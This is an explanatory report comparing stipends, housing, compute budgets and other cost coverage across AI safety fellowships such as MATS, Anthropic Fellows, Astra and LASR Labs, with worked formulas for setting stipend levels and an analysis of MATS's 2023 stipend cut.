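# Stipends and Cost Coverage in AI Safety Training Programs

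## What AI safety programs pay and cover

AI safety training programs are courses and research placements that prepare people to work on the risks from advanced AI. Most last one to six months. Participants, whom most programs call fellows, join a cohort, work on a project with an experienced researcher as mentor, and aim to finish with a paper, a dataset, a policy report or at least skills that employers will recognize. MATS, the largest program, says it aims to relieve a shortage of talent in AI security and in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It reports 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. Many programs look for newcomers. MATS welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, held at a research center in Berkeley, California, requires no experience in AI safety.

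Pay tends to depend on a program's format. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers the technical skills they need before they can do research. MATS, Astra and LASR Labs are full-time research fellowships of three to five months. At LASR Labs, which is in London, small teams take a project through to publication. SPAR and AI Safety Camp offer part-time remote projects that people do alongside a job or a degree. Anthropic and MATS also run salaried residencies for people who can already lead their own research.

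The money comes from philanthropic funders, AI companies and individual donors. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have supported nonprofit programs. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own fellowships. Individual donors give smaller sums. The type of funder partly explains the size of the stipend, because a nonprofit has to pay it from a grant that also covers staff and offices, while a company can compare it with the cost of employing the same person.

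### What a package can contain

A stipend is money for living costs that a program pays to a fellow, usually without an employment contract. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it said that fellows would not be its employees but would receive a weekly stipend and access to benefits. Residencies and a few newer fellowships instead put participants on a payroll, which changes their tax and insurance position even when the advertised amount is the same.

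In-kind support is whatever a program gives in place of cash. Housing is the expensive item. MATS covers housing, meals and travel. It provides rooms in Berkeley and a housing stipend in London, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of routes into the field. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs a summer fellowship near Harvard, has offered either a room or up to $2,500 a month toward one, plus daily lunch and dinner. ARENA covers travel, visa expenses, accommodation and meals. Astra's benefits include a workspace and shared daily meals, but not housing.

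MATS and Constellation both describe their programs as "fully funded," but only one provides housing. Fellows in the other have to find their own in one of the most expensive rental markets in the United States. Because the phrase has no fixed meaning, anyone comparing or writing offers needs an itemized list of what is covered.

Visa support determines whether many foreign applicants can attend. MATS helps with the J-1, the American visa for exchange visitors, and Constellation also guides international applicants through the visa process. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, who need full-time work authorization in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada before they start. Applicants without that authorization cannot receive its stipend, which is about twice Astra's.

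Compute, the processing time and model access that experiments consume, is a research cost rather than income for the fellow. Anthropic's launch terms gave fellows access "collectively" to about $10,000 per fellow per month for compute, human data and other research spending. The money was pooled, so a fellow whose project cost less did not keep the remainder.

MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for compute on its technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. Adding the larger compute budget to the stipend gives a misleading total of $22,400 a month, since only the stipend, 29 percent of that total, is available for living expenses. Compute matters to good applicants because it determines which experiments they can run, but funders should treat it as part of the research budget.

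### Who bears the cost of a fellow's time

Someone always bears the cost of the weeks a fellow spends on a program, either in cash or in lost earnings. Programs handle this cost in five ways.

A program can charge tuition, as a university course does. The participant then pays the fee and loses earnings, while the organizer can run the program without a large grant. Charging tuition is unusual in AI safety, though directories may make it look rarer than it is. For example, cleverhack's map lists only programs that have funding for participants, cover their costs or are free to join.

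Other programs are free to join but don't pay participants. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are near this end of the range, and they can attract people because they take up only part of the week, so participants can stay in school or keep their jobs. A full-time program on the same terms would be limited to people with savings or with parents who can help.

Some programs pay stipends only on request. The organizer asks each accepted participant whether money would help them take part, and pays those who say yes. A software engineer on a full salary may decline, while a student who would otherwise work evening shifts may accept. A small budget can then support more of the participants it would help, but the organizer has to trust the answers, and participants have to be willing to ask for money.

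Most full-time research fellowships are fully funded by a nonprofit. Every fellow receives the stipend regardless of means, and most packages add some in-kind support. MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, CBAI and the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, England, all work this way, as do fellowships at Pivotal in London, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. ARENA is a borderline case because it covers nearly all the costs of attending, but cleverhack lists no stipend for it. A participant who pays rent at home still loses money by going.

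In the fifth arrangement, company pay, an AI developer funds the fellowship, supplies the mentors and sets the research priorities, and the stipend starts to resemble a tech industry salary. These fellowships tend to offer little in-kind support. Anthropic, for example, provides a desk and research funding, and fellows pay for everything else from their stipends.

### Current programs compared

Programs quote pay by the week, by the month or as a lump sum, so their stipends are easier to compare as a weekly full-time rate. This is the stipend divided by the program's length in weeks and scaled to 40 hours a week. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks of full-time work, or £1,154 a week. Because a month is longer than four weeks, a monthly stipend has to be multiplied by 12 and divided by 52, so MATS's $6,400 a month comes to $1,477 a week. Part-time pay also has to be scaled up to 40 hours,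 so a hypothetical $150 a week for 10 hours' work becomes $600.

The rows for LASR Labs, ERA and ARENA follow cleverhack. The CBAI row describes a past summer round.

| Program | Length | Hours | Stipend | Weekly full-time rate | Costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | 40 a week | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 | Workspace; benefits that vary by country; compute of about $15,000 a month |
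| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 21 weeks | 40 a week assumed | $3,850 a week, according to a reposted notice | $3,850 | Workspace; compute |
| Constellation's Astra | 5 months | Full-time | $8,400 a month | $1,938 | Workspace; shared meals; visa support; compute of about $15,000 a month for empirical research |
| MATS Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Full-time | $6,400 a month | $1,477 | Housing; meals; travel; workspace; visa support; compute of up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month |
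| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full-time | £15,000 | £1,154 | Food; workspace; travel support |
| CBAI summer fellowship | 2 months | Full-time | $8,000 | $923 | Housing, or up to $2,500 a month; lunch and dinner; workspace; compute |
| ERA Fellowship | 10 weeks | Full-time | Yes, but no amount on cleverhack's map | – | Meals; transport; visas; research expenses |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Full-time | None listed | – | Travel; visas; accommodation; meals |
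| SPAR | About 3 months | Part-time | None as standard | – | Remote, so few costs arise |
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months | Part-time | None as standard | – | Remote, so few costs arise |

The weekly rate of $1,477 for MATS may be too low. If MATS pays three full monthly installments for its 12 weeks, the total is $19,200, or $1,600 a week. The compute budget hints that MATS does count this way, since cleverhack lists it as $2,000 a week, which matches the $8,000 a month in MATS's own announcement only if a month has four weeks. The same map entry lists the stipend as $1,250 a week, well below what MATS advertises for the same cohort. MATS's own number is the one to use, because programs change their rates between cohorts and directories can be out of date.

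In both Berkeley and London, the company rate is almost exactly double the nonprofit rate. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week to Astra's $1,938, and £2,310 to LASR Labs' £1,154. Astra is the closer comparison because its fellows share a building with Anthropic's. Constellation runs that Berkeley workspace and handles applications for Anthropic's program, and OpenAI's fellows can work there too. Some of Astra's listed mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI take part through their employers' own fellowships. Two fellows in the same building may therefore be doing similar research, one for $8,400 a month and the other for about $16,700. If a nonprofit sets its stipend without considering what the companies pay, its fellows will probably notice the difference.

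Cash figures are less useful for comparing nonprofits. Astra pays $2,000 a month more than MATS, but MATS covers housing, meals and travel. A fellow who would spend more than $2,000 a month on those three is better off at MATS, while one who already lives in Berkeley with cheap rent may be better off at Astra. CBAI's $923 a week also looks low if the housing it provides isn't counted.

MATS offers fellows an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, 20 percent more than the main program's stipend. More than 80 percent of those who apply for the extension receive it. The announcement promises continued mentorship and compute during the extension but does not separately mention housing. If a fellow had to start paying rent, it would quickly use up the extra $1,280 a month.

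Pay also varies by location within a single program. Anthropic's British stipend of £2,310 is 60 pence for each dollar of the American one, or about $3,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The Canadian stipend is worth about $3,070 at C$1.40 to the dollar. Fellows in Britain and Canada therefore receive roughly a fifth less than those in the United States for the same 40 hours. Ordinary technology salaries are also lower in those two countries.

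### How company pay reached its present level

Anthropic launched its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with onboarding planned for March 2025. Its launch announcement set the stipend at $2,100 a week for six months of full-time work. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellowship Offers $2,100 Weekly Stipend and $15K Compute Budget* (2025) reported the same rate at the end of July 2025, although the research budget had grown from about $10,000 to about $15,000 a month. The round that closed to applicants on January 12, 2026 offered $3,850 a week, an increase of 83 percent within about six months.

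Total pay per fellow rose much less, because Anthropic shortened the program from six months to four over the same period. A fellow in the pilot could earn $54,600 over 26 weeks, while a fellow on the current terms earns about $66,700 over four months, or 22 percent more. The total matters more than the weekly rate to somebody who has to cover a year's rent, but the weekly rate is the natural measure for comparing the fellowship with a salaried job.

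A second source, a University of Chicago listing, also gives the same three rates in dollars, pounds and Canadian dollars. The program has grown beyond its pilot. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and it has recruited for a cohort that starts in January 2027.

A company can use a fellowship to recruit. Anthropic reports that more than 35 percent of its past fellows went on to join it full-time. Four months of joint work tests a researcher far better than a day of interviews, so if the company would otherwise pay recruiters and risk bad hires, part of the stipend is a hiring cost. A nonprofit whose fellows join other employers doesn't get this saving. This is one reason the company rate is a poor default for nonprofit programs, even those that could find a donor to match it.

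OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot that would run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows would receive a monthly stipend, compute support and mentorship, and could work at Constellation or remotely. The announcement does not state the stipend amount and refers applicants to the application form for it. Scholars World, a site that reposts scholarship notices, lists $3,850 a week, visa support, a free workspace and up to $15,000 a month of compute. A repost is weaker evidence than the form itself, but the stipend figure is probably right because it matches Anthropic's exactly and OpenAI's contact address for applicants belongs to Constellation, which also recruits for Anthropic.

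The stipend comes to about $81,000 before tax, at $3,850 a week for the 21 working weeks between September 14 and February 5. One summary of press coverage put the total at more than $111,000, but a fellow would have to stay for 29 weeks to receive that much. Including compute does not explain the difference, since $15,000 a month for nearly five months would add about $70,000 and bring the total to more than $150,000. No reading of the advertised terms gives the $111,000 figure.

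### Pay above the fellowship rate

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic opened a residency for professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior grade at technology companies). Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $6,700 to $9,600 a week. The previous high for a short research program at an AI company was $3,850 a week. The pay reflects residents' experience in their earlier fields. They need no background in machine learning, and the program sets aside time for them to learn it.

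Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and is open to researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Applicants need a completed or in-progress PhD, or equivalent research experience. Fellows write tests of how well Claude reasons in their field and use the model to work on open problems there. Only part of this is AI safety work, and the fellows are on the payroll of an employer of record, a firm that acts as the legal employer for another company. The position belongs in this comparison mainly because it has "fellow" in its title and pays up to two and a half times as much as the Anthropic Fellows Program.

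Nonprofits have started to pay salaries too. According to cleverhack, the MATS Residency lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year (roughly $3,000 to $5,500 a week), plus benefits and up to $25,000 for relocation. It takes up to 30 people a year, who pursue their own research agendas. The upper part of that salary range exceeds what Anthropic pays its fellows, so the twofold gap between companies and nonprofits holds for newcomer programs but not for nonprofit pay in general.

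OpenAI's residency is a six-month route into AI research that isn't specific to safety. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists a compensation package of $210,000 but doesn't specify whether that is an annual rate. An annual rate would work out to about $4,000 a week, close to the fellowship rate, while a six-month total would be about $8,000 a week. The annual rate is more in line with what the other programs pay.

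### Doctoral stipends, predoctoral posts and internships

For younger applicants, the alternative to these programs is likely to be a doctorate, a research assistantship or an internship. A PhD student in the United States on the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship receives $37,000 a year, or about $710 a week. In Britain, UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, set its minimum doctoral stipend at £20,780 for 2025–26, or about £400 a week. Universities often pay more, and doctoral students usually do not pay their own tuition.

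Predoctoral fellowships, which are research jobs for people who plan to apply for a PhD, pay somewhat better. *Fellowship and Benefits for Research Fellows*, from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, lists a living stipend of $54,600 for 2024–25, or $1,050 a week. Stanford also provides health insurance and covers tuition for up to one class each quarter. A fellow in Anthropic's pilot could earn the same amount as the Stanford stipend in six months.

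Technology internships pay more than either. In 2025, Meta advertised US research scientist internships for PhD students at about $7,650 to $12,100 a month, or roughly $1,770 to $2,800 a week. These internships are perhaps the closest match to a technical AI safety fellowship among the posts a young researcher can get, since the work, length and required skills are similar.

The nonprofit programs fall in the middle of these figures. MATS's cash stipend, before counting housing, is about twice the National Science Foundation's rate and 40 percent above Stanford's predoctoral stipend, but below the bottom of Meta's range. Astra's stipend is in the lower part of that range. LASR Labs pays nearly three times the British doctoral minimum. CBAI's cash stipend is lower than Stanford's predoctoral stipend, though a free room may more than make up the difference. Joining one of these programs does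 not usually mean a pay cut for a student or recent graduate, but it almost always does for a mid-career software engineer.

Anthropic's stipend of $3,850 a week is more than five times the National Science Foundation's, nearly four times Stanford's, and more than a third above the top of Meta's range for interns. Over a full year it would come to $200,200. That is an experienced engineer's salary, which makes sense because Anthropic originally aimed the program at mid-career technical professionals and set the pay with them in mind. PhD students who get in also receive it.

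Comparing weekly rates means little at the bottom of the range. Someone who spends ten hours a week on SPAR keeps their doctoral stipend or salary and gives up evenings and weekends, or perhaps some paid tutoring. A student who attends an unpaid bootcamp such as ARENA during a vacation gives up very little, while an employee gives up a month of wages or most of a year's leave.

Weekly rates make short programs look better paid partly because they ignore how long the pay lasts. A doctorate pays for several years and Stanford's post for at least one, while a fellowship ends after three to five months and often leaves the fellow looking for work. A MATS fellow who spends 12 weeks on the program and the next 12 applying for jobs averages about $740 a week in cash over the whole period, or $800 on the more generous count, which is barely more than the National Science Foundation pays a graduate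 student.

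## How to set the amount

An organizer can base a stipend on what fellows need to live on, what they would earn elsewhere, what similar programs pay, or the lowest amount people say they would accept. These methods can produce very different amounts. Former MATS fellows would on average have taken part for as little as about $2,200 a month, while a doctoral fellowship at MIT pays about $4,400 and Anthropic's fellows receive about $16,700. The right choice depends on whom a program wants to attract and what else it provides.

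### A floor from living costs

A full-time program should pay at least enough for a fellow to finish it without going into debt. The minimum for one person is

floor = (L + H) / (1 − t)

where L is monthly spending on things the program does not provide, H is the bills that continue at home, and t is the share of the stipend that goes in tax.

Suppose a program provides housing, travel and most meals, and a fellow spends another $700 a month on other food, a phone, insurance and leisure. If the fellow also owes $1,300 a month for a room at home and pays 20 percent tax on the stipend, the minimum stipend is $2,500 a month. For a fellow who has given up the room, it is $875.

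This method assumes that the organizer knows a typical fellow's expenses. An organizer who has a single graduate student in mind will set the floor too low for a parent who pays for childcare. An organizer also can't tell from living costs whether someone with a better offer will come. The floor works best as a check on the other methods.

Remote programs can vary the minimum stipend by country. According to *Is there a stipend for participation in the program?*, Major League Hacking sets the stipend for its software fellowship by track and country of residence, and tells fellows that the money can offset some of their expenses but won't replace a full-time job. In-person programs have less reason to vary the minimum, because their fellows pay the same local prices and differ mainly in their bills at home.

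### A match to outside options

Matching the outside option means paying what a fellow would otherwise earn. It assumes that people compare offers on pay alone. In practice a fellow also gets training, contacts and a line on a résumé, so a better description is that a person joins if

s + v ≥ w

where s is the stipend, v is what the rest of the program is worth to them, and w is what they would earn elsewhere. Setting s equal to w overpays anyone who values the program for itself. It can also underpay an employee who has to resign in order to attend, because that person risks more than 12 weeks of wages.

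A larger difficulty is that fellows in the same cohort have different outside options. MATS asked its Winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done without the program. About 24 percent named independent alignment research without a mentor, which often pays nothing, 21 percent named a job at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 percent would have taken classes. Matching an engineer's salary would have given most of these people far more than they needed, but paying them a student's income would have meant a large pay cut for the engineers.

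An organizer who uses this method therefore has to decide which applicants the stipend should attract. If a program that recruits mostly students paid as much as Anthropic, it would spend much of the money on people who would have come anyway.

### A match to similar programs

Copying another program's stipend is quick and reduces the chance of losing applicants over pay. But it assumes that the other organizers had good reasons for the amount they chose and that the two packages are alike, including the in-kind support.

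Agreement between programs can also be misleading. After MATS settled on $30 an hour for Winter 2023–24, Constellation chose the same rate for its own winter programs. The match therefore added little to whatever evidence MATS had, though a third organizer might have taken it as a sign that two leading programs had independently found the right level.

Organizers can also compare their stipends with academic ones. MATS pointed out that its $30 an hour was more than comparable academic mentorship programs offered. MIT's doctoral rate from June 2026 is $4,397 a month, or about $1,015 a week. MATS paid 23 percent more than that in Autumn 2026 and will pay 58 percent more in Winter 2027, plus housing. Some premium for a short program seems reasonable, but organizers can't determine its size from this comparison.

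MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the Winter 2027 stipend as $1,600 a week, which means the advertised monthly figure covers four weeks. An organizer who paid that amount each calendar month would pay about 8 percent less than MATS does.

### Asking for the lowest acceptable stipend

The fourth method is to ask people directly for the smallest stipend at which they would still take part, which avoids having to guess w and v. MATS is the best-documented example in AI safety.

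In Summer 2023 MATS fellows received $40 an hour for eight weeks, or $12,800 for full-time work. MATS then surveyed its alumni and found that many would have come for less. On average they would have accepted $2,160 a month, which is $13.50 an hour at 40 hours a week. About 35 percent said that they would have taken part for free. Without those people, the average minimum was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. (The figures don't quite fit together, since they imply an overall average of about $2,270, but the gap is too small to matter.)

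MATS and AI Safety Support, the nonprofit that paid the stipends, chose $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, for Winter 2023–24. That was more than double the average minimum and would have satisfied 85 percent of the surveyed alumni.

The 85 percent figure is the most useful one for setting a stipend because it shows what share of candidates an amount would satisfy. An organizer should decide what share of good candidates the stipend must satisfy, then set the amount accordingly. A program that instead pays the average minimum loses everyone whose minimum is higher, and people who would come for free lower that average without making anyone else cheaper to recruit. By choosing $4,800, MATS in effect accepted that about 15 percent of people like its alumni would want more.

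When MATS asked some alumni why their numbers were so low, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and the housing, food and office space that MATS provided. Some had expected low pay when they moved into AI safety. These answers limit how far the survey applies elsewhere, because someone who would accept $2,160 a month with a free room in Berkeley would presumably ask for much more without the room. One alumnus who would have come without a stipend still thought it was useful because it showed applicants that the program was serious.

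MATS gave two caveats about its alumni survey, which it said would apply at any stipend level. Alumni answered knowing how valuable the program had turned out to be, which applicants can't know. The survey also missed people who never became alumni because the stipend was too low.

Both caveats bias the answers in the same direction. Hindsight lowers the minimum stipend that satisfied alumni report, and the survey misses the people with high minimums. The share of potential fellows whom $4,800 would have satisfied was therefore probably below 85 percent, but the survey can't show how far below. A survey of applicants, including those who decline an offer, would give a more accurate estimate.

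MATS also heard of one person who did not apply because of the lower stipend. It said it expected some such cases even at the best possible rate, as any program with a limited budget should. One known case is weak evidence about the total, because people who decide not to apply rarely write in to explain why.

### The trade between pay and places

MATS cut the stipend to fund more fellows. The number of places a budget can support is

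N = B / (s + k)

where B is the budget for the cohort, s is the stipend per fellow, and k is the other cost of adding one fellow, such as housing, food, travel and compute. Rent on an office that the program would need anyway does not belong in k. It should come out of the budget first.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for the 2026 programs. If that includes the $15,000 stipend for Summer 2026, the other costs per fellow are $25,800, and a budget of $1 million would support 24 fellows. At the Winter 2027 stipend of $19,200, with other costs unchanged, the same budget would support 22, so raising the stipend by 28 percent would reduce the number of places by about 9 percent before rounding.

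The number of places falls by a smaller percentage than pay rises because the stipend is only 37 percent of the cost per fellow. Even with no stipend, the program could offer only 38 places, since it would still have to house and feed everyone. In a remote program with no other costs, the same 28 percent raise would cut the number of places by 22 percent. Organizers who provide housing and compute therefore lose fewer places by raising pay than the size of the stipend suggests.

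The formula can also be rearranged to show how much an extra place costs the other fellows. Adding one person to a cohort of N cuts everyone's stipend by (s + k) / (N + 1). For a cohort of 120 at $40,800 each, that is $337 per fellow, or $28 a week over 12 weeks. For a cohort of ten, it would be more than $3,700 per fellow.

### Did the MATS cut pay for 18 more fellows?

MATS reported that lowering its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let it accept about 18 more fellows. The Winter 2023–24 program had 63 fellows and lasted ten weeks. At $30 an hour, each full-time fellow received $12,000, for a total of $756,000. At $40 an hour, each would have received $16,000, and the same money would have covered about 47 fellows, or 16 fewer.

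A training phase may account for the missing two. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS, ran a month of remote training before the main program, and 24 of his trainees received $4,800 each. At the old hourly rate, each would have received $6,400. If MATS had kept those 24 paid places at that rate, the remaining stipend money would have covered 45 fellows in the main program, 18 fewer than 63. This reconstruction matches the reported number, but MATS did not publish its calculation.

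In a footnote to its claim that lower stipends fund more people, MATS said its budget was not really fixed, because a lower cost per fellow might encourage donors to give more. That could fund more places than the formula predicts. MATS did not estimate the effect, and the footnote doesn't explain the figure of 18.

Both versions of the calculation count only stipends, but each additional fellow also needed a room, meals and travel. MATS later told donors that each additional fellow in that cohort had cost $22,400. If that figure includes the $12,000 stipend, the other costs came to $10,400, and each fellow would have cost $26,400 at the old stipend of $16,000. The money that supported 63 people would then have supported about 53, so the cut paid for nine or ten places, or 11 if the savings from the training phase are included.

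If other costs were higher, the gain would be even smaller. MATS put the cost of a fellow in the Summer 2023 cohort at about $35,000, excluding staff time. At that cost, the cut paid for six or seven places.

The figure of 18 could still be right if stipends were funded separately and MATS had enough other money to house the extra people. There is some evidence of separate funding. For the previous cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,240,840 in grants to AI Safety Support and made a separate grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another of the program's partners. But the grants to AI Safety Support were well above the roughly $770,000 that 60 fellows would have received for the main phase that summer, so they probably paid for other things too. The estimate of about ten is the better guide for a funder who covers all the costs.

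The cohort barely grew, from 60 fellows in summer 2023 to 63 the following winter, but the program lengthened from eight weeks to ten. At full-time rates, stipends for the main phase came to about $768,000 in the summer and $756,000 in the winter. Compared with the summer program, the lower hourly rate therefore mostly paid for two more weeks. The comparison with 45 or 47 fellows only shows what would have happened if MATS had lengthened the program without cutting pay.

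Whether the cut was worthwhile depends on who turned down a place because of it. If 15 percent of the people offered a place had turned it down over pay, nine or ten of the 63 places would have gone to the next candidates on the list. MATS described the people it narrowly rejected as generally quite talented, so replacing a few fellows with them might have weakened the cohort only slightly, and ten extra places would easily make up for that.

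MATS justifies its demanding selection process by saying that most of its expected impact comes from a small number of exceptional people. This is also the argument against the cut, because those people are likely to have good outside options and some may be among the 15 percent. Losing even one or two of them could outweigh the gain from ten additional fellows of ordinary quality. To assess this risk, MATS would need to know whether the alumni with high minimums were also the ones mentors rated highly, which an average across alumni can't show. It reported no such comparison.

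### MATS's rate since 2022

The Winter 2023–24 cut was probably the second. In 2022, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran MATS and offered $16,000 for eight weeks in Berkeley, or $50 an hour for full-time work, plus $6,000 for the preceding training and a two-week trial project. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, the call for the next summer's applicants, listed the same amounts as the past stipends for the two phases. In the call for Winter 2023–24, MATS offered $12,000 for both phases together and said it was short of funding. Anyone who compared the two calls would have thought the reduction was much larger than a quarter.

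The table counts the main program only and assumes 40 hours a week.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 8 weeks | $16,000 | $50 |
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $12,800 | $40 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $12,000 | $30 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 weeks | $12,000 | $30 |
| Winter 2026 | 12 weeks | $14,400 | $30 |
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $31.25 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $12,500 | $31.25 |
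| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $40 |

MATS also offered a total of $12,000 in its call for Winter 2024–25, and again for Summer 2025. The total listed in MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Winter 2026 rose to $14,400 because the program was longer. The hourly rate stayed the same until Summer 2026, when MATS raised it by about 4 percent.

For Autumn 2026, MATS advertised $5,000 a month for ten weeks. *MATS Program Autumn 2026 ($12.5k stipend)* (Ogar, 2026) listed the total as $12,500, which again assumes a four-week month. That total comes to $1,250 a week, the rate cleverhack's map still shows for MATS.

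The next cohort's stipend is 28 percent higher, which returns the rate to $40 an hour, where it stood before the survey. At 3 percent annual inflation, though, a fellow in January 2027 would need about $44 an hour to match what $40 bought in the summer of 2023. Inflation also gradually cut fellows' real pay during the long period at $30.

MATS gives no reason for the raise in its Winter 2027 announcement or its answers to applicants. A shortage of applicants probably doesn't explain it. MATS received about 2,200 applications for Summer 2026, when it paid $31.25 an hour, and made about 120 offers. It had received 429 applications for Winter 2023–24, when it paid nearly the same hourly rate. Interest in the field has grown so much since then that application numbers are weak evidence about the effect of pay.

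MATS may have raised the stipend because strong candidates were choosing better-paid programs, such as Astra or the company fellowships, or because it had more money, or both. Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving. For a cohort of 120, the extra $4,200 per fellow costs $504,000, enough for about 11 more fellows at the new rate if other costs have not changed.

### When mentors limit the cohort

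The number of mentors also limits the size of the cohort, because each fellow needs a mentor and a mentor can supervise only so many people. If the mentors together can take M fellows, the cohort size is the smaller of M and B / (s + k), the number of fellows the budget covers. When the budget covers more than M fellows, the program can raise the stipend without shrinking the cohort until the surplus runs out.

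In the earlier example of a $1 million budget and other costs of $25,800 per fellow, if the mentors can supervise 20 people, the program can spend $50,000 per fellow. It could therefore raise the stipend from $15,000 to $24,200 without losing any places. Keeping the stipend at $15,000 would leave $184,000 unspent. If there were mentors for 30 people, money would again be the limit, and any raise would reduce the cohort.

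In 2022, SERI named mentor time as the limiting constraint on MATS. By Winter 2023–24, money was also limiting, and MATS could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It allocated places according to how much it thought each mentor's next fellow would add, up to a maximum set by the mentor. Most mentors received fewer fellows than they had asked for, but some received their maximum. Extra money would have created places only with mentors below their maximum, so a program can face a trade-off between larger stipends and more places for some mentors and not for others.

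Funding then improved. MATS told donors in 2024 that it needed no more money for that year's summer program, although it was still raising funds for the following winter. Lower stipends that summer would have funded more places only if mentors had been willing to take more people. Nearly all the mentors in the previous winter's program had said that one more fellow would take time away from their own projects.

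A shortage of strong applicants can also limit a program. In Summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no application met their standard. In such cases, a program with spare money might do better to raise the stipend or advertise more widely than to look for more mentors.

An organizer with a surplus should still consider whether the money could help mentors take more fellows. MATS employs research managers, who meet fellows every week and report their progress and problems to the mentor. MATS expected that, in a cohort with enough funding, research managers would allow mentors to supervise more people. If that works, hiring another research manager adds places, which a higher stipend can't do.

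Higher stipends can still mean fewer places overall, even when the current cohort can't grow. MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three, and Kidd said that it also wanted larger cohorts and a residency for senior researchers, so money it can't use in one cohort could pay for places in the next. A funder who supports several programs might also take $184,000 that one program can't turn into places and fund a dozen fellows at another with available mentors.

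Programs with very low costs run out of mentors before they run out of money. A commenter on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* put SPAR's latest intake at about 300, roughly three times that of MATS, and noted that growth is easier for a remote program that pays no stipends. With s at zero and k close to it, the number of participants SPAR can take depends much more on how many mentors will give up a few hours a week than on its budget.

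## What a stipend is worth after housing, travel and tax

Fellows on the same stipend can keep different amounts of it, depending on their rent. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* lists a CBAI stipend of $10,000 for nine weeks, or $4,815 a calendar month before tax, plus weekday meals and free housing for fellows from outside the area. A fellow in CBAI's housing who has given up a room in another city pays no rent. One who still owes $1,300 a month for a room elsewhere has $3,515 left, and a local who pays $1,800 for an apartment near Harvard has $3,015.

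CBAI's rule is meant to cover costs the program causes, and the local fellow would have paid that rent anyway. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it favors people who can drop their old rent. They save the rent they would have paid anywhere, while a fellow with a lease elsewhere only avoids paying rent twice.

### A room, an allowance or cash

MATS and CBAI provide housing directly. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, gives fellows from outside the city £2,000 toward housing, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic lists no housing support, so its fellows pay rent from their stipends.

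An organizer who rents many rooms at once, for one cohort after another, can usually get a better price than a fellow who needs a furnished room for 12 weeks. Landlords prefer longer stays, and a foreign fellow may have no local credit history or guarantor. Program housing also saves fellows from having to search for a room from abroad in the weeks before they start. Fellows who live together see more of each other, and MATS considers day-to-day contact within the cohort a core part of its program. But fellows also have this contact in the office, so price is a stronger argument for shared housing.

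However, the organizer has to pay for empty rooms and spend staff time on repairs and disputes. Fellows lose some privacy, and quarrels at home carry over into work. A shared house also suits single people best. A parent may have to leave the family behind or turn the room down and pay for an apartment. Housing families is possible, at least for longer programs. Harvard's Loeb Fellowship, which lasts an academic year, tries to house fellows with their families and has both individual apartments and shared housing, according to its *Financial Matters*.

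A flat housing allowance gives fellows more freedom and the organizer a predictable bill. Pivotal's £2,000 comes to £963 a month. A fellow who stays with friends for £600 keeps the difference, while one who wants a studio pays the extra. CBAI once offered a choice between a room and up to $2,500 a month, which helps families and people who need quiet but makes it harder for the organizer to know how many rooms to book. If "up to" means the program repays actual rent, fellows also have no reason to look for anything cheaper than $2,500, whereas a flat allowance would give them one.

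Paying only cash is the simplest arrangement, and it suits a program whose fellows are spread over several cities. Anthropic accepts remote fellows anywhere in the United States, Britain or Canada, so housing them all would be impractical. But the stipend then has to be large enough for someone with no local contacts to rent at short notice.

Organizers can decide whether to offer a room or cash by comparing what the room costs the program with what it saves the fellow. If a place in a shared house costs the program $1,500 a month and the fellow would otherwise pay $2,200 for a short-term rental, the room is the better use of the money. Cash is better if the fellow already has a $900 room nearby.

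### Travel, meals, visas and health insurance

Travel is a small part of most packages. MATS pays for the journey to and from Berkeley or London, and Pivotal covers travel to London. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offers "support for traveling to London", which may not mean the full fare. None of the three mentions visits home during the program, which matter most to fellows with partners or children.

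Free weekday lunches and dinners cover ten of a week's 21 meals. MATS and CBAI provide both, and so does Pivotal, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026), a site that lists fellowships. GovAI provides only lunch. If a dinner costs £10, the free dinners are worth about £217 a month. Free meals are worth less to a parent who goes home for dinner or to someone whose diet the caterer can't accommodate.

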